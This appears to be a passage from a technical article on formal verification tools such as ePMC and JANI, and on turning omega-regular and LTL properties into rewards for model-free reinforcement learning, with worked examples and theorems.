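JANI has lasted better than many proposed standards. Every model in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a shared collection for testing tools, must be available in the format. In *Momba*, Köhl, Klauck and Hermanns (2021) call it "well-entrenched" among researchers in the field, though Hermanns is Hahn's former adviser. JANI has also spread to robotics, where software described in CONVINCE's *Quick Start* translates models of robot components into JANI for checking.

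### How ePMC compares with other tools

Budde and colleagues hoped that JANI would make a competition possible, and the first, QComp, took place in 2019. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports the results. Hahn entered ePMC, and all the authors had a tool in the competition or helped to develop one. The organisers ran every tool on the same computer, with 30 minutes for each problem, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value.

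Four general model checkers all supported 43 of the problems. When settings could be tuned to each problem, ePMC solved 28 of the 43, mcsta (a tool from Twente) 31, PRISM 41 and Storm all 43. With default settings, PRISM solved 39 and Storm 37, while the totals for ePMC and mcsta stayed the same. With these settings, ePMC was the fastest tool on only one of the 63 problems it supported.

This is a poor result for ePMC as a general tool, but it is not evidence about the method from Beijing, because the competition left out LTL. It covered the probability of reaching a state, expected rewards and long-run averages. Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017) introduced Storm in *A STORM is Coming*. Storm could not check LTL properties then, and they left IscasMC out of their speed tests because it focused on complex LTL properties.

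The QComp organisers promised in the 2019 report to include LTL in the next edition, but they again kept to basic properties in 2020. By then QComp listed Turrini, not Hahn, as the person entering ePMC. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that the tool took part in only one track. ePMC relied on value iteration, which improves its estimates step by step and stops when they barely change. The estimates can still be far from the true value at that point, so ePMC could not enter the tracks that required guaranteed precision.

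It is unclear whether anyone still maintains ePMC. The project page names Turrini as the contact and invites feedback, but the page is probably old, because it describes support for expected rewards as "in progress" while the 2019 report already lists rewards among the tool's features. The latest paper on the tool seems to be the 2022 one on agents' knowledge.

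## Liverpool, Belfast and Twente: turning long-run properties into rewards

A model checker needs to know the probabilities in a model, but a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. Model-free methods do this without first estimating the system's probabilities. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a score for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the score for the action it took part of the way towards the reward just received plus the best score available in the next state. It usually multiplies the next state's score by a discount factor slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

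Long-run properties are hard to express as rewards. The obvious scheme gives one point for each accepting transition of the automaton that tracks the property. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this scheme gives the worse policy, or rule for choosing actions, more reward. One policy takes an accepting transition every ten steps. Under the other, there is a 0.5 chance that every step takes an accepting transition and a 0.5 chance that none does. The second policy earns an average of 0.5 points per step, compared with 0.1 for the first, even though it satisfies the property only half the time and the first always does.

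Hahn, Schewe and Wojtczak gave Liverpool as their affiliation on this paper, and Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi gave the University of Colorado Boulder. The six built their automata using a translation from earlier work in Beijing, which Hahn, Schewe and their co-authors had presented in 2015 for model checking.

### Why the group prefers formal objectives

In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues call translating a designer's intent into rewards a significant challenge. They argue that logic helps because designers can use it to state the objective precisely, and a program can then derive the rewards. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Hahn, Perez and colleagues add that people often design rewards by intuition and trial and error, whereas building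 safety-critical systems rigorously requires formal specifications throughout.

These are the joint views of six authors. Hahn's University of Twente page lists reinforcement learning of linear-time properties among his topics but does not mention AI safety. The argument is limited because a designer can also write the wrong formula, but a short formula is easier to read and criticise than a table of rewards.

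### The trouble with Rabin automata

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at this problem in 2014, using deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, and each pair consists of a bad set and a good set. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, with a penalty for bad transitions and a bonus for good ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the property with probability 1, then for one of the pairs, maximising the reward with a large enough penalty produces such a policy.

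Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are goals and the opposite corner is forbidden. In each cell the agent can rest or go, and going takes it to one of the two adjacent cells at random. It must eventually stay in either goal cell forever, without ever entering the forbidden one. The agent can easily do this by going once and then resting forever.

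The automaton has a separate pair for each goal cell, so each reward function favours only one of them. An agent that lands in the other goal cell leaves it to try again. If both directions are equally likely, half of these departures end in the forbidden cell. The probability *x* of success therefore satisfies *x* = 1/2 + 1/4 · *x*, which gives *x* = 2/3 instead of 1. The other reward function has the same problem with the goals swapped.

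### Ending the run with a small probability

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the choice between pairs because it has a single set of accepting transitions. All its guesses come before the first accepting transition. In the grid, the guess that the agent will stay in a goal cell can come after the agent has reached one. The agent learns when to make this guess, just as it learns when to rest or go.

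Some limit-deterministic automata cannot delay their guesses until the relevant outcome is known. In this grid, an automaton that had to guess the goal cell at the start would be right only half the time. The Beijing translation, which uses a single jump from the subset part to the breakpoint part, produces suitable automata. Using them does not lower the probability of success in any finite MDP.

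The rewards come from a small change to the combined system. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the run ends in success with probability 1 − ζ (zeta) and continues with probability ζ. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so maximising the expected reward maximises the chance of success. The agent does not need a model for this, because a separate program follows the automaton, draws a random number at each accepting transition and signals success to the agent.

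After *n* accepting transitions, the chance of having succeeded is 1 − ζ^n. With ζ = 0.99, a policy that keeps accepting forever succeeds with probability 1, however long it takes between accepting transitions. A policy that accepts ten times and then never again should get 0, but it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. This error shrinks to about 0.01 for ζ = 0.999 and tends to 0 as ζ tends to 1. In the example with two policies, the reliable one now correctly gets 1 and the other 0.5.

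For finite MDPs and suitable limit-deterministic automata, the main theorem states that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, any policy with the highest chance of success also has the highest probability of satisfying the property. The proof bounds how far a policy's chance of success can exceed its true probability of satisfying the property. The excess is at most (1 − ζ)*f*, where *f* is the average number of accepting transitions the policy takes before the run settles into a group of states that it never leaves. If this bound is smaller than the gap in the probability of satisfying the property between the best policy and the next best, a suboptimal policy cannot have the highest chance of success.

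Suppose one policy satisfies the property with probability 0.05 and otherwise never takes an accepting transition, while another takes exactly ten accepting transitions and always fails. With ζ = 0.99, the first policy scores 0.05 and the second scores 0.096, so the policy that always fails ranks higher. The bound requires (1 − ζ) · 10 < 0.05, so any ζ above 0.995 ranks the first policy higher.

The agent cannot calculate this threshold, because *f* and the gap depend on probabilities it does not know. In practice, the user picks a value close to 1 and hopes it is high enough. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by another group, proves that no translation into discounted rewards that is fixed without knowing the probabilities is correct for every system, even when the objective is simply to reach a state or avoid one.

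The one exception is that if some policy satisfies the property with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only a policy that never fails can succeed with probability 1.

### First experiments and Mungojerrie

The group tested the method in its own tool, Mungojerrie, which reads models in PRISM's language, derives the rewards and runs the learning algorithm. Mungojerrie also contains a model checker, which has full access to the model and can therefore compute how good the learned policy is. Hahn co-wrote a 2023 paper on the tool, which by then also had learning algorithms for games and several ways of turning properties into rewards.

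The 2018 paper covers 21 models with between 3 and 122 states. In all of them, the model checker confirmed the probability the agent had learned. In 19 of the models, the best achievable probability was 1. Any ζ is safe in theory in that case, so these tests provide little evidence about the threshold. The best probability in the other two was 0.823, for a "frozen" grid with 16 states, and 0.5.

A low ζ can fail in practice even where every value is safe in theory. One model has two chains of about 20 states each. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in states where the property fails, while the second has none until it reaches states where the property holds. With ζ = 0.5, the first chain succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^20, which is within a millionth of 1. After 20,000 episodes, Q-learning did not distinguish the two chains, so it mixed them and satisfied the property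 only half the time. At higher values of ζ, the probability of satisfying the property jumped to 1.

The version published in 2019 included larger models. Learning took under four seconds on a mutual exclusion protocol with 27,600 states, even though the protocol combined with the automaton had about 780,000. A grid with two moving agents and 20,736 states took 12 minutes and 300,000 episodes. Both models are small compared with most real control problems, and this form of Q-learning stores a separate score for each state and action.

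### Automata that suit a learner

Limit-deterministic automata have a drawback for learning. The automaton's one guess may be among a very large number of options, and it cannot be undone. A model checker can find the right option by working backwards from the good outcomes, but a learning agent has to try the options.

In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) asked which automata are safe to use. They call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance with guesses made step by step equals the best probability of satisfying the property. Deterministic automata and suitable limit-deterministic ones qualify. An automaton that has to predict the next coin toss does not, because it will eventually guess wrong.

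They also found a way to prove that other automata are good for MDPs, using a two-player game. The first player moves through an automaton already known to be good for MDPs, and the second answers each move by reading the same letter in a new automaton. The new automaton is also good for MDPs if it recognises the same property and the second player can always produce an accepting run when the first does, without seeing future moves. Some automata that are good for MDPs fail this test, for example because the second player would need to know which letters will recur, so the paper adds a weaker version in which the first player has to reveal some of this information.

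The main result is the slim automaton, which has at most two options at each step. It can continue the breakpoint construction or drop all unmarked states, and taking the second option counts as accepting. This solves the problem with "from some point on, always *b*", where the first automaton state never gets a mark and so prevents every breakpoint. Dropping that state leaves only the one that allows only *b* from then on, and breakpoints then occur as long as *b* does.

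Slim automata are usually not limit-deterministic. Hahn and colleagues report that an agent learns better with automata that leave less room for wrong decisions and let it correct those decisions later. They admit that these qualities are harder to measure than the number of options. Slim automata have no similar advantage in model checking.

### Earlier rewards

The ζ method also delays rewards. The agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average to earn one when ζ = 0.99, and 10,000 when ζ = 0.9999. Until the first reward, it gets no feedback on which of its actions were useful.

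The 2020 paper therefore separates two requirements. Rewards are *faithful* if maximising them maximises the probability of satisfying the property, and *effective* if the agent learns from them quickly. It proposes two alternatives to the original scheme:

- *Total reward* gives one point at every accepting transition, while the run still ends with probability 1 − ζ each time. The expected total is the original chance of success divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.
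- *Discounted reward* never ends the run. The first accepting transition earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ² and so on, with no discount for the steps in between.

With ζ = 0.99, accepting forever is worth 100 under either scheme and accepting ten times is worth about 9.6. The ratio is the same as before, but the first reward comes at the first accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues also showed that Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, with its two linked discount factors, amounts to combining the Hahn group's discounted reward with the ordinary discount in Q-learning.

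They compared these schemes and the obvious one, which gives a point for each accepting transition, on 11 models. The search for good settings took 207,900 runs and over 100 days of processor time. Discounted reward performed about as well as the original scheme overall. It was faster on a grid with random wind, taking 4 seconds to the original's 52, but slower on some other models. Total reward did badly even though its rewards also come early. Those rewards vary a lot from run to run, and Q-learning tends to overestimate such rewards, here by a factor of up to about 3.5.

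The obvious scheme was slower on most models but still found good policies. In one model, a risky policy accepts at every step with probability 0.9 and a safe one accepts at every second step with probability 1. The obvious scheme should reward the risky policy more, but the agent chose the safe one. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not yet found the policy with the highest reward. An unfaithful reward can therefore produce a good policy in a test but a worse one after more training.

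All of these results also depend on an ordinary discount factor, which the group set to 0.99999. Without one, Q-learning can converge to wrong values or fail to converge. In theory, the factor must be high enough for the particular system.

### Games, ranked objectives and a limit

The same six authors extended the approach to stochastic games in 2020, where a second player works against the agent, and to ranked objectives in 2021. There, the agent first maximises the probability of meeting the most important objective, then uses the next one to choose among the policies that do so. Another paper from 2021 covers branching processes, in which one object can turn into several.

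In 2022 Hahn and colleagues returned to Rabin automata and explained why nobody had found faithful rewards for them. Suppose an agent can produce *a* or *b* at every step, and the property is "from some point on always *a*, or from some point on always *b*". A deterministic Rabin automaton needs only two states for this, one for each letter. "Always *a*" and "always *b*" both satisfy the property with probability 1, so faithful rewards must make both optimal. Under the usual ways of adding up rewards, including discounted and average reward, choosing at random between two optimal policies at every step is then optimal too. But an agent that does this never stops producing both letters, so it violates the property.

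No rewards that depend only on the automaton and on fixed parameters such as ζ can repair this. The result doesn't rule out adding memory. In the example, it is enough to add a third state that the automaton enters whenever the letter changes, because the agent then only has to avoid entering it infinitely often. The proof also rules out these rewards for generalised Büchi automata, such as the one for the robot with two rooms, unless the automata are first converted to ones with a single accepting set.

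Some tasks have both a long-run property and a numerical goal. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines omega-regular objectives with reward machines, which are finite automata whose numerical rewards can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. Its algorithm learns policies as close to optimal as the user requires.

### Limits on learning, and average rewards

None of these theorems establishes how long an agent has to train. Yang and co-authors proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022) that no general answer exists for most LTL properties. A learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of steps only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the property holds. This is true of "reach the storeroom within ten steps" but not of "never fall down the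 stairs".

To see why, suppose one route is perfectly safe and another carries a tiny risk of a fall on each trip. An agent that uses the second route forever will fall with probability 1, but after a thousand trips the routes may look identical. A smaller risk takes more trips to detect, and the size of the risk is unknown. This problem applies to every learning method, not just the one with ζ. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi later published *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) without Hahn. Given Yang's theorem, a guarantee of this kind has to rely on extra information about the system.

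Other researchers have used the average reward per step, which seems well suited to infinite runs. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved that every omega-regular objective can be translated into average rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The rewards must come from a reward machine with finite memory, because they also proved that rewards without memory are not enough in general. The translation improves on the ζ method because the user no longer has to guess a safe value of ζ. They also proved that their learning algorithm converges, but only in the limit, as Yang's result would suggest.

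Most earlier methods, including those with ζ, repeatedly return the agent to its starting state during training, which may be impossible for a real robot. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns in a single uninterrupted run and, in the paper's tests, did better than methods based on discounting. Somenzi and Trivedi are among its authors, but Hahn is not. The method requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate the property. It can therefore handle "always eventually in the storeroom", but not "never in the stairwell".
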